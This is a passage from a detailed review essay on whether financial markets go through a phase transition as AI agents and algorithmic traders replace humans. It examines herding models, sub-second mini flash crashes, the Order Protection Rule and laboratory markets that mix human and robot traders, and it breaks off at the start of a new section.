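# Whether markets dominated by AI agents will undergo a phase transition as humans leave the loop

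## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Computer programs have traded on financial markets for many years. Most are algorithmic traders, which place orders automatically, often by following simple rules. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a review of the field, these programs changed how easily assets change hands, how prices absorb news and how much prices swing within a day, long before language models arrived. An AI agent is a newer kind of system, today usually running on a large language model, that chooses and carries out economic actions with little human direction.

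Some researchers suspect that as machines take over more decisions, a market's collective behaviour could change abruptly once people play a small enough part, much as water turns to ice at a definite temperature. Physicists call such a change a phase transition. Alternatively, the market might just gradually become faster or cheaper.

The narrow form of the claim concerns financial markets, and *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) was the first paper to argue for it from price data. The wide form concerns whole economies in which AI agents shop, bargain, set prices and run parts of firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) comes close to the wide form. It argues that small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another, but it does not specify a critical point.

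Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a more general warning in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They list phase transitions among five destabilising patterns in groups of AI agents, along with feedback loops, cycles, chaos and shifts away from the conditions in which the agents learned. In a phase transition, a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly change how a system behaves. They define this formally as a bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears or a new one appears as some parameter changes. Their example comes from work by Leonardos and Piliouras, who varied how readily learning programs explore untried actions, not the share of humans. They classify the best-known financial case, the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, under feedback loops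 rather than phase transitions. The report therefore defines phase transitions and gives a reason for concern, but it offers no evidence that removing people would cause one.

### How orders move prices

Most exchanges match trades through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose 100 shares of a company are on offer at $10.00, 200 at $10.01 and 300 at $10.02. A buyer who wants 250 shares at once takes all 100 at $10.00 and 150 at $10.01. The lowest remaining offer is then $10.01, so the purchase has raised the price by one cent. If each quantity had been half as large, the same purchase would have used up the offers at the two lowest prices and raised the price by two cents.

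A market's depth is the quantity it can absorb before its price moves by a given amount. Its inverse, price impact, is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Much of the depth comes from market makers, which are firms or programs that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between their two prices. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, explains that some market makers have a formal duty to keep quoting so that others can always trade. If market makers withdraw their offers, depth falls and each order moves the price more.

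Traders also influence one another through price. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, treats a price change as a rough public signal of what everybody else wants. A trader who buys because the price has just risen is following the crowd. When many traders do this, or respond alike to the same news, they herd, and most of the market ends up on one side. But Bouchaud also notes that a rising price deters buyers. Anyone who argues that markets will tip therefore has to explain why rising prices would attract more buying than they deter.

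### Three ways for people to leave the loop

Humans can leave the loop in three ways, and one can happen without the others. They can stop acting in the market, so that machines make a growing share of the decisions. They can keep acting but become too slow to matter. Or they can stop approving and overriding what the machines do.

When software calculates every price in a shop, it does nearly all the pricing work, but a manager may still review the prices before they go live. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, describes both pricing algorithms that only advise human managers and algorithms that set a firm's prices outright.

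People can lose the ability to keep up with a market while they are still trading in it. Share prices sometimes lurch within a few seconds, which leaves staff little chance to step in. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) compares such lurches in 2014 and 2021 with those in 2007 and 2008, when people and machines still traded side by side. People were already too slow to respond to the fastest events in those earlier years.

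Human supervision can disappear even when a market moves at a human pace. Hadfield and Koh borrow an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Anyone could keep up with such an agent, but people would use it so that they don't have to. A single such agent among thousands of human sellers would also barely change the share of trade done by machines.

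Evidence about speed cannot by itself settle a claim about the share of humans in the market, because the two can change separately. A rule that delayed every order by a few seconds would give people time to react, but it would not add any human traders or do anything about an agent that works unsupervised for months.

### What makes a change a phase transition

Two quantities define a phase transition. The control parameter is the condition being varied, such as the temperature of water or the share of trades that machines make. The order parameter is the collective property that changes in response, such as how far traders act alike. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) distinguishes three possible responses. In a discontinuous transition, the order parameter jumps at some point. In a continuous transition, it begins to rise from zero at a definite point, without a jump. In a crossover,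 it changes a great deal but has no critical point. Only the first two are phase transitions, though a crossover can look very much like either on a chart.

The simplest model of mutual influence shows where a critical point comes from. Let each trader either buy (+1) or sell (−1), and let m be the average over everybody, so that m = 0 is an even split and m = 1 means that all are buying. Let J stand for how strongly each trader leans towards what the others are doing, compared with the randomness in his own choice. The population is at rest when the lean that traders observe equals the lean that their responses produce:

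m = tanh(Jm)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of one. Bouchaud traces the social use of this equation to the physicist Wolfgang Weidlich and to the economists Brock and Durlauf. Physicists already used it to describe a magnet.

If J is 0.8 and 55 percent of traders happen to be buying, then m = 0.1 and their response is tanh(0.08), just under 0.08. The imbalance keeps shrinking with each round toward m = 0, the only solution. If J is 1.2, the same imbalance produces a response of tanh(0.12), about 0.119, which is larger than 0.1. The imbalance then grows until m settles near 0.66, with about 83 percent of traders buying, even though nothing in the news favours either side. A chance imbalance toward selling would instead end with about 83 percent selling. The critical value is J = 1. Above it, the value at which m settles rises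 continuously but steeply, and is already about 0.37 at J = 1.05.

The same model can also produce jumps when it includes an outside pressure F, meaning good or bad news that reaches everybody, so that m = tanh(Jm + F). With J at 0.8, traders shift smoothly as the news worsens. With J at 1.2, a population of buyers mostly keeps buying at first. As F falls from zero, m slides from 0.66 to about 0.41, and then, when F passes roughly −0.056, it drops at once to about −0.73. Taking the bad news away does not bring the buyers back unless F also rises to about +0.056. This is called hysteresis, which means that undoing a change requires going well past the point at which it happened. Between those two values of F the market has two stable states, and which one it is in depends on its history.

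The equation has no term for machines, so the claim also requires that replacing people with machines raises J. If, hypothetically, people respond to the crowd with a strength of 0.8 and machines with a strength of 1.2, the average passes the tipping point of 1 when machines make up half of the market. If the machines' strength is only 0.95, the average stays below 1 even in a market with no humans, so there is no tipping point. And if machines follow the crowd less than people do, their arrival makes herding less likely. The claim therefore depends on how strongly machines respond to the crowd, which has to be measured.

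De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, made one such measurement outside markets. They showed language models the current opinions of a group of 50 and asked them to choose between two options, with no reason to prefer either. Nine of the ten models followed the tanh curve closely. The more capable models were above the critical value, while the weaker ones tended to be below it. For most models, the pull of the majority weakened as the group grew. The models date from the time of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, and they had nothing at stake and no price movements to discourage them from following the majority. The experiment still shows that the equation can describe language models and that J can be measured for a given model.

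### Four rival hypotheses

In its alarming form, the claim is that markets will change suddenly for the worse. The change could instead be gradual or for the better, or there could be no change in kind.

A gradual change can still be severe. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish systemic risks that strike all at once, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from those that build up slowly, such as rising polarisation on social media. A market that lost a little depth every year would be an example of the slow kind, and a search for a critical point would not detect it.

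The case that AI agents will not change markets in kind rests on their resemblance to human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) documents language-model traders that behave in ways also found in human investors, such as trading more when their beliefs diverge, as theory predicts. If that holds generally, a market of AI agents should work much as a human one does. But the same study finds that the agents act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. Hadfield and Koh caution against simply relabelling the humans in economic models as machines, because evidence on how AI agents behave is thin, the systems change quickly, and small departures from human behaviour can compound.

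*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides direct evidence for improvement. It simulates a market with a market maker, traders who act at random and traders that run on language models. As the language models' share rose, the gap between the price and the asset's true value shrank steadily for all three families of model. The language-model traders agreed with one another, and their shared view was correct. The result is limited because the models replaced random traders, who are a poor stand-in for people, and had accurate information about the asset's value. It also supports two of the hypotheses at once, because the change was both gradual and beneficial. Whether a change is sudden is separate from whether it is harmful, so an improvement could also be sudden.

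Tsvetkova and colleagues review the research on mixed markets and find that algorithms remove mispricing and shrink bubbles in some settings but cause price spikes in others. The balance between benefit and harm depends on how common the algorithms are, how fast they decide and how good their information is. These findings are consistent with any of the four hypotheses.

### Four tests

Evidence for a phase transition as humans leave the loop should meet these conditions:

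1. The study names a control parameter, and that parameter tracks the human share or, failing that, people's speed or supervision.
2. It measures an order parameter, such as the degree of herding, market depth or the distance between price and value.
3. The change in the order parameter grows sharper as the number of traders increases.
4. Where the authors say that the transition is discontinuous, they find hysteresis or two coexisting states.

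The opening condition rules out the example in Hammond and colleagues, where the parameter is a setting inside the learning programs. Showing that a market of machines behaves differently from a market of people is not enough either, because those two end points are compatible with a jump, a smooth slope or anything in between.

Hysteresis is easy to look for in a simulation by raising the machines' share step by step, lowering it again, and seeing whether the market retraces its path. This test is seldom possible in real markets, because firms that have automated their trading rarely go back. Coexisting states are harder to detect, because although they can make identical starting conditions lead to different outcomes, so can ordinary noise. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes that vary substantially between repeated runs of markets with a mixture of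 language models. To tell whether coexisting states or noise caused this variation, one would have to check whether the outcomes cluster around two values.

A striking threshold is easy to produce in a small simulation, so a test has to account for the size of the system. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) points out that, strictly speaking, a phase transition exists only in a system with infinitely many members. In a finite system, such as a market, the change is smoothed out. Researchers therefore repeat the simulation at several sizes and check whether the change becomes sharper as the number of agents grows.

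*Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* (Toral and Tessone, 2007) shows two ways a threshold can behave as a population grows. In a model by the physicist Serge Galam, people meet in small random groups and adopt the majority view, with ties going to one favoured opinion. If groups have up to five members, the favoured opinion takes over the whole population whenever more than about 35 percent hold it at the start. The range around that figure where the outcome is uncertain shrinks with the square root of the population, from about three percentage points among a thousand people to a tenth of a point among a million, so the threshold is real and stays in place. When people are instead fixed on a grid and talk only to their neighbours, a small population also shows a clear threshold, but it falls towards zero as the population grows. By the paper's formula, it falls more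 than fiftyfold between 225 people and a million.

Physicists disagree somewhat about what to call a transition whose threshold shifts with the size of the system. *Around the gap between sociophysics and sociology* (2007) says it is not a phase transition under the standard theory, but that it can matter in societies because they are finite. Toral and Tessone go further and say it is misleading to claim there is no transition. Both views have the same practical consequence for markets. If a simulation with 50 traders tips when 60 percent of them are machines, that figure can't be assumed to hold for an exchange with many thousands of participants until simulations of other sizes have produced it too.

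A test can also miss a real transition, because transitions look smooth in small populations and steepen only as the population grows. *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026) demonstrates this in a model of conformity and dissent. A gradual change among a few dozen simulated traders is therefore weak evidence against a critical point. The study locates the critical point with the Binder cumulant, a statistic that describes how the order parameter fluctuates. When the cumulant is plotted for different population sizes, the curves cross at the critical value. *WolfSociety* (2026) draws on comparisons of this sort to study collective failure in simulated societies of AI traders, although it varies the number of harmful agents, not the share of humans.

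## Sub-second price jumps in US shares, the first evidence offered

The first evidence that a real market had already changed phase came from jumps in US share prices that were too brief for anyone to react to. Johnson and colleagues searched millisecond price records for many shares on several exchanges between January 2006 and February 2011. They counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was an equivalent rise. The definition came from Nanex, a market-data company where one of the authors worked. Later researchers often call both crashes and spikes mini flash crashes.

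The search found 18,520 events, about 14 per trading day. On 4 November 2009 one share fell 14 percent in 25 milliseconds, and on 1 October 2010 another rose 26 percent in the same time. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a typical person needs about a second to notice a signal and act on it. They note that even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted minutes, so people had time to take part.

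They inferred from these events an abrupt transition between a mixed phase, in which both people and machines move prices, and an all-machine phase with many very fast jumps. *Scientific Reports* published the 2012 preprint in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

### How the sizes of the jumps change

The argument for a transition is based on the sizes of the jumps. Over longer periods, price changes roughly follow a power law, in which moves above a given size become rarer by the same factor each time that size doubles. For example, if moves above 2 percent are eight times rarer than moves above 1 percent, moves above 4 percent are eight times rarer again.

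Johnson and colleagues fitted a power law to the sizes of all events that lasted longer than a minimum time, calculated how good the fit was, and repeated this with lower minimums. With a minimum of one second, the fit was very good. Its p-value was close to 1, which means that chance alone would usually produce departures from the law at least as large as those in the data. The fit quickly broke down as they included shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes.

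They read these times as the limits of human reaction. They suggest the two differ because most traders own shares, so a sudden fall alarms them and they act as fast as they can, while a sudden rise needs no urgent response. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and a theory that allows a different reaction time for each direction is harder to refute than one that predicts a single time.

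The power law may also fit well above one second partly because there are fewer long events. Jumps that lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as jumps that lasted 900 to 1,000, and a small sample seldom gives strong grounds for rejecting a power law. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures show the same break, so their method is less likely to have created it. But the break could have several causes. For example, if short and long jumps arise in different ways, a sample that mixes them would also depart from a power law.

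### The crowding model

To explain the break, Johnson and colleagues use a model with N traders, who may be people or programs. Every trader sees the same record of the last m price moves, written as a string of 1s for rises and 0s for falls. With m = 3, there are eight possible records, from 000 to 111. A strategy assigns an action, buy or sell, to each possible record. Each trader has at least two strategies, tracks how well each would have done recently, and uses the best one. A trader whose strategies have all done badly stays out of the market until one improves.

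Eight records would allow 256 different lists, but many of these are nearly the same, and the model works with only 2^(m+1) strategies, which is 16 when m = 3. The control parameter is the number of strategies per trader:

α = 2^(m+1) / N

With 101 traders and m = 3, α is 0.16, so about six traders share each strategy. When a strategy does well, the traders who hold it tend to switch to it and buy or sell together, without copying one another. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, about ten for each trader, so few traders act alike.

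In the model, a crash can start after three falls in a row, when the shared record reads 000. If strategies that sell after 000 have built up good scores, many traders sell at once and the price falls again. The record still reads 000, so they sell again, and the fall continues until the scores no longer favour selling. If traders have built up an equally strong tendency to buy after 111, the price can later shoot back up. The model therefore produces both a crash and a rebound without news or an unusually large order.

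The order parameter is σ, the standard deviation of the price changes. When α is below 1, it lies between the following value and √2 times that value:

σ = N · √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / √(3 · 2^(m+1))

When α is above 1, it is approximately:

σ = √N · √(1 − N / 2^(m+1))

Both formulas assume that nearly all the traders trade at every step. For 101 traders they give these results:

| Memory m | Strategies | α | σ |
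|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.16 | 14.6 to 20.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.32 | 10.3 to 14.6 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.63 | 7.3 to 10.3 |
| 6 | 128 | 1.27 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 256 | 2.53 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 10.1 | 9.5 |

If all 101 traders tossed coins, σ would be about 10. It is slightly lower than that at m = 9 and up to twice as high at m = 3. σ is lowest just above α = 1, and at m = 5, on the crowded side, its range still includes the value for m = 9. This market therefore becomes more volatile than a very diverse one only if the number of strategies falls well below the number of traders, which takes more than crossing the critical value.

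The formulas also give different values at α = 1, where the second gives no fluctuation. Each is an approximation for one side of the boundary, and together they can't show how sharp the change is.

Johnson and colleagues stress that σ grows in proportion to N in the crowded phase but only with the square root of N in the other phase. If the number of traders doubles to 202, σ doubles to between 29 and 41 when m = 3, but rises by only a third, to 12.7, when m = 9. This contrast depends on holding m fixed, so that each new trader also lowers α. If the number of strategies grows in proportion to the number of traders, α stays the same and σ grows with the square root of N in both phases. The model's market is unstable because there are too few different strategies, and human newcomers who chose from the same short list would also make it more unstable.

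### Whether the jumps show people leaving the market

Johnson and colleagues give two reasons for equating a low α with an all-machine market. First, people have free will and many ways to override their programs, so a market with people in it should have a large variety of strategies. Second, programs that trade within a fraction of a second have to be simple and can use little past information, so m should be small. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Neil Johnson says that such programs are more likely to adopt the same behaviour and form a "cyber mob".

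Both reasons are guesses about how traders behave. The preprint does not measure m, N or the number of strategies in the real market, so we cannot tell from it whether α was above or below 1. Simple programs can also differ from one another. One remedy in the preprint is to add traders with randomly chosen strategies, which would shrink the jumps by a factor of up to √2, and these traders could be programs.

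A more basic problem with the price data is that the control parameter is the duration of an event, not the machines' share of trades. Both supposed phases existed in the same market on the same day, since a half-second jump belongs to one and a 1.2-second jump to the other. At best, the data show that price jumps differ in kind on either side of human reaction time. To show that the market changed as people left it, Johnson and colleagues would have had to test whether jumps of a fixed duration changed abruptly as the machines' share rose, but they pooled five years of events instead.

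They also did not know who was trading. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that telling them apart may require "additional data concerning the identity of trades".

### A rule that protects only the best prices

Later in 2012, Golub, Keane and Poon offered a rival explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They blamed the way US law treats orders when several exchanges trade the same share. The Order Protection Rule forbids an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it protects only the best price at each exchange, not the offers queued behind it.

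Suppose exchange B has a bid for 100 shares at $10.00 and another for 5,000 at $9.99. Exchange A has bids for only 100 shares at each of $10.00, $9.95, $9.90 and so on. A trader wants to sell 600 shares on exchange A. The rule requires 100 of them to go to B, at $10.00. The trader can then sell the other 500 on A at successively lower bids, the last hundred at $9.80. The price on A has fallen by 2 percent in an instant, although B had a buyer for all 500 shares at $9.99.

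This can happen in two ways. The trader can use intermarket sweep orders, which tell an exchange to fill an order at once without checking prices elsewhere, but must also send orders to take the best quotes on the other exchanges. Or the trader can send an ordinary order to A, which forwards enough to B to use up the best quote there and then fills the rest from its own list. Either way, a single decision to sell can produce a run of trades at falling prices long enough to meet the definition of a mini flash crash.

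Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events, about 28 percent of all those recorded in 2006–2011. They came from September to November 2008 and May 2010, the four months with the most events. On average, the price moved 2.45 percent over 19 trades in 413 milliseconds. Intermarket sweep orders started 67.9 percent of the events and automatic forwarding started 4.6 percent. The remaining 27.5 percent fitted neither pattern. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which carried the sweep label.

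Sweep orders accounted for 87 percent of all trades in these events. Golub and colleagues cite an estimate that such orders made up 32 percent of trading volume during the crash of 6 May 2010. Their heavy use in mini flash crashes is good evidence that they play a part, but the label does not show how many traders were involved. If several programs reacted to the same signal with sweep orders, the event would still fall into the first category. The sample also covers unusually turbulent months.

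Johnson and colleagues argue that a rule aimed at falling prices, such as a restriction on short selling, can't be the cause, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. *Mini Flash Crashes*, a review of the dispute by Laly and Petitjean (2019), quotes this argument from the 2013 article. But the argument doesn't rule out the Order Protection Rule, which applies to buying and selling alike and so should produce crashes and spikes in similar numbers.

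Golub and colleagues think the likely cause is high-frequency traders, algorithmic traders that depend on extreme speed, because the events happen so quickly and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders themselves. They call this speculation. They also find that in 38 percent of the events the best displayed quotes disappeared before the public data feed could report it. Fast programs withdrawing their offers could explain this. Over the following minute, the gap between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.58 percent. The two accounts therefore differ less about whether machines are involved than about whether a crash requires many of them.

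Splitting trade between exchanges does not seem to be enough to cause the jumps. Félez-Viñas studied Italian and Spanish shares and found that trading across several exchanges reduced the number of mini flash crashes and sped up recovery, according to Laly and Petitjean. If her result carries over to the United States, the gap in the rule is the more likely cause.

### Whether one order or many moved the price

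Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, tested the two accounts against each other. The best available price should move in many small steps if a crowd of fast programs causes a crash, and mostly in one big step if a single large order does. They found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008 among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, one order moved the best price by at least 0.5 percent. In 40 percent of the crashes and 45 percent of the spikes, one order alone moved the price past the 0.8 percent threshold.

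They conclude that their results do not support Johnson and colleagues. Most of these events did not require a machine, since a person can send a large order, but a program can send one too. The abstract of the published version, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, is accordingly more careful than the preprint. It says that most of the events are "not necessarily" due to feedback in high-frequency trading, where the preprint says that they are not primarily due to high-frequency trading. Their data were also accurate only to the second, a serious weakness in a study of events that last less than a second. About 40 percent of the events had no such dominant order, so crowding could have caused those.

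Johnson and colleagues found that the ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested that the jumps might be linked to the slow breakdown of the financial system after 2006. Braun and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. They compared the order books of Goldman Sachs, which had 124 jumps in 2008, and Apple, which had nine. Goldman's book had many empty price levels and therefore little depth. Large orders were also more common during the financial crisis. Thin order books and large orders could have produced both the jumps and their concentration in financial shares.

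*Ultrafast Extreme Events* extends this work to 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021, with much more accurate clocks. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before the jumps began, and the largest price steps tended to occur when little had been traded. Most jumps happened shortly after the main session opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their standing offers. The study therefore attributes the jumps to momentary gaps in the order book, which any trader can create by cancelling an offer. It adds that trading at such moments is too sparse for a chain of rapid reactions to develop.

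The study also concludes that the jumps do not depend on the mix of people and machines, because the pattern looked much the same in 2007–2008 as in 2021, when programs did nearly all the trading. This comes closer to testing the effect of the human share than Johnson and colleagues' analysis does, and it is evidence against a sudden change between those years. But the study covers only three periods and, like theirs, can't identify traders. It would also miss a transition that happened before 2007, since all three periods would come after it.

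The number of events doesn't show a steady rise with automation, although growth after 2014 remains possible. There were about 5.8 events per share per year in 2007–2008, 5.3 in 2014 and 14.6 in 2021. The 2021 figure includes 444 events in American Airlines shares on one day in January, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy. Without those events, it is about 10. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison, because the later ones contain only heavily traded shares and include trading outside normal hours.

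### Studies that identify fast traders

Some later studies have part of the identity data that Johnson and colleagues asked for. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) uses data that distinguish high-frequency traders from everyone else. Laly and Petitjean describe its sample as more than 45,000 extreme moves on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009, measured over ten seconds. On average, high-frequency traders dampened these moves by taking the other side of other people's trades, and the study found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the moves. When several shares jumped at once, however, high-frequency traders took more from the order book than they supplied.

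Braun and colleagues found that 9 percent of the seconds with a mini flash crash or spike had more than one. On 10 December 2008, six energy companies had eight crashes between them within a single second. Traders responding alike to a common signal could have caused this, whereas a single order for one company's shares could not. Simultaneous jumps are therefore a better place to look for crowding than the thousands of isolated ones.

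Other studies with identity data reach different conclusions. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) finds that high-frequency traders made crashes worse by using up standing offers when the market most needed them, even when the exchange was paying those traders to supply offers. According to Laly and Petitjean, an earlier version of the paper found that these traders started about 70 percent of 65 crashes in French shares in 2013. The paper's method looks for sustained price moves in one direction, so the result need not hold for runs of ten ticks within 1.5 seconds. A research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, as described by the trade publication Markets Media in *HFTs Not to Blame for ‘Flash Crashes’?* (2018), points instead to brokers who give their clients direct access to the market.

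*High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) examines the events that most closely match those of Johnson and colleagues. It applies the Nanex definition to 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and describes the behaviour of high-frequency traders around and during these crashes as "ambiguous". Even a clear finding would not have settled the main question, because these studies separate very fast traders from all others, a group that includes slower programs as well as people.

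*Crowdedness mispricing crashes and spikes* (2025) develops a measure of how crowded very fast trading is in the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index. The measure predicts flash crashes and spikes more reliably than either price volatility or a standard measure of one-sided order flow. This gives some support to the part of Johnson and colleagues' theory in which many traders take the same positions, but it does not establish a critical level of crowding, or that crowding grew because people left.

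News may also cause the jumps. Johnson and colleagues thought this unlikely because the jumps are so brief, but *Cross-Section of Mini Flash Crashes and Their Detection by a State-Space Approach* finds that they become more frequent around major announcements, and suggests that this is because markets absorb information ever faster. If so, machines would be causing jumps by doing a useful job more quickly, without a phase transition. However, the study defines mini flash crashes more broadly than Johnson and colleagues did, so it may be detecting a different kind of event.

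Thin order books and single large orders can explain many of the jumps, and crowding may explain some of the rest, especially those that hit several shares at once. None of these studies varied the number of people in a market while keeping everything else the same. Laboratory experiments can do this, and Johnson and colleagues' claim prompted several attempts.

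## Laboratory markets that mix human and robot traders

In a laboratory market, volunteers trade over networked computers for real money, and the experimenter can add algorithmic traders, which researchers call robots. Unlike someone studying stock exchange price records, the experimenter knows which trades people made, decides how fast the robots act, and can run the same market again with one thing changed.

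The experimenter also knows what the price should be. In a method the economist Vernon Smith developed around 1960, the experimenter privately tells each buyer the most he may pay for a unit and each seller the least she may accept. Traders keep the difference between their limit and the price. If a buyer with a limit of 318 and a seller with a limit of 164 trade at 241, each earns 77. From all the limits, the experimenter can calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Traders usually meet in a continuous double auction, where they can post and accept offers at any time, as on most exchanges.

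### Robots at four speeds

Johnson and colleagues' preprint appeared in February 2012, and a month later the UK Government Office for Science commissioned a laboratory test of it. Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, ran ten-minute markets with twelve traders. Three human buyers and three human sellers each had a robot counterpart, which received the same limits at the same moments. The 24 human traders were Bristol students in four groups of six. Each group played six markets, and a software failure spoiled one of the 24 markets.

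The robots estimated the equilibrium price from recent trades and gave up some profit when necessary to trade. All the robots in a market paused for the same time between actions, which was 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. This range extends well below and well above the one second that Johnson and colleagues give for human reactions.

If people and robots mix at random, about half of all trades should be between two people or two robots. If robots trade too fast for people to keep up, this share should rise.

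| Robots' pause | Markets | Trades between two of a kind | Share of available profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 98.3% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 98.1% |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 98.4% |

Prices behaved much the same at every speed. They started about 10 percent away from equilibrium and ended about 1 percent away. The robots earned 0.4 to 1.8 percent more than the people throughout. Only who traded with whom changed with speed.

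Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* (2013), present these markets as tentative first evidence of the transition under controlled conditions. They place the boundary between 0.1 and 1 second because only the fastest robots pushed the share reliably above 50 percent. But they say the effect looked like "a progressive response rather than a step-change".

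The figures fit that description better than they fit a boundary. The share rose by 6 points when the pause fell from ten seconds to five, although both are much slower than human reactions. It rose by only 4.3 points between one second and a tenth of a second, where the transition is supposed to be. The four averages are also too few and too noisy to show whether the share rises abruptly or gradually. If each market had the 144 trades that theory predicts, and each trade were an independent coin toss, chance alone would typically shift a six-market average by about 1.7 points.

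Humans and robots also traded with each other far too often to count as two separate markets. Even with the fastest robots, 41.5 percent of trades were between a human and a robot.

The experiment's design could have caused this partial separation. A human buyer, a human seller and their two robot counterparts all received new limits at the same time. Two fast robots could therefore trade before either person had entered a price, which left the two people to trade with each other. In later experiments with the same software, De Luca's *Why Robots Failed* (2015) measured how long traders took to complete orders that were profitable at the equilibrium price. The median was between 0.1 and 1.7 seconds for robots and between 10 and 20 seconds for people, depending on the robots' rules.

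If people took about as long in the Bristol markets, where they had to read the screen, choose a price and type it in, the relevant human timescale was more than ten seconds. Robots that paused for five seconds would already have had an advantage, which could explain why the share rose between ten seconds and five. The separation would then grow gradually with the robots' head start, without any critical speed. This explanation is untested. The robots' speeds were also less distinct than their settings suggest, because even a ten-second pause ended early when the robot received a new limit or was notified of a trade, and this could have made a sharp change look gradual.

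### A flaw that made fast robots look harmful

These results came from a second attempt. Two weeks earlier, Cartlidge and Cliff had run 24 similar markets in which people earned 11.3 percent more than robots and trades kept taking place at prices more than 5 percent away from equilibrium. The people's higher earnings puzzled them, because robots had beaten people in the first experiment of this kind, at IBM in 2001.

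Cartlidge and Cliff traced the problem to a flaw in the robots' order rule. A robot accepted the best price available whenever the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was less than 15 percent of the selling price. If the best offer to buy was 200 and the best offer to sell was 225, the gap was 11 percent, so a robot would pay 225 if its limit allowed, even if it estimated the equilibrium price at 210. People seem to have profited by posting greedy prices and waiting for robots to accept them. Cartlidge and Cliff lowered the threshold to 1 percent and ran the second set of markets.

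The flaw also affected an earlier Bristol study, Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), by Marco De Luca and colleagues. They found that robots no longer clearly beat people when new limits reached the traders gradually instead of all at once. Slowing the robots also seemed to change how the market behaved, though the researchers wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions. Cartlidge and Cliff, two of the study's four authors, later advised readers to treat its conclusions with "extreme doubt" until they were independently replicated.

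This correction weakens the laboratory support for a phase transition. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) reports seven flawed markets from 2011 alongside the corrected ones from 2012. In the flawed markets, traders earned 96.0 percent of the available profit when robots paused for ten seconds and 93.6 percent when they paused for a tenth of a second. The whole loss came from the human traders, whose efficiency on this measure fell from 96.3 to 90.6 percent. In the corrected markets, robot speed made no detectable difference to efficiency.

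Johnson and colleagues, in the published version of their article, cite the Bristol work as finding an efficient phase when machines act about as slowly as people and an inefficient phase when they are faster. That description fits the flawed markets but not the corrected ones.

Cartlidge and Cliff still think the flawed markets show that people can reduce the effects of badly behaved machines if the machines are slow enough. They report a 2016 pilot study at the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, China, in which robots could post offers that would lose them money. Prices settled near equilibrium when the robots paused for ten seconds, but not when they paused for a tenth of a second. This suggests that a market may lose the protection people provide when they can't keep up. But both comparisons used only two speeds, so they can't show whether the protection disappears suddenly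 or gradually.

De Luca later found a second handicap. The robots could work on only one order at a time, while people could have several in the market at once. He ran 24 more markets in Madrid, with and without each handicap. With both handicaps, robots earned 18.4 percent less than people. When he removed only the one-order rule, the deficit shrank to 1.8 percent. When he lowered only the 15 percent threshold, the robots earned 3.4 percent more than people, and with neither handicap they earned 3.6 percent more. However, a single group of six students appears to have played all the markets for each combination, so differences between the groups may account for part of these results.

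The robots in the corrected Bristol markets still had the one-order rule. De Luca measured profits, prices and timing, so his results don't show whether the rule also affected who traded with whom.

### Participants who run their own robots

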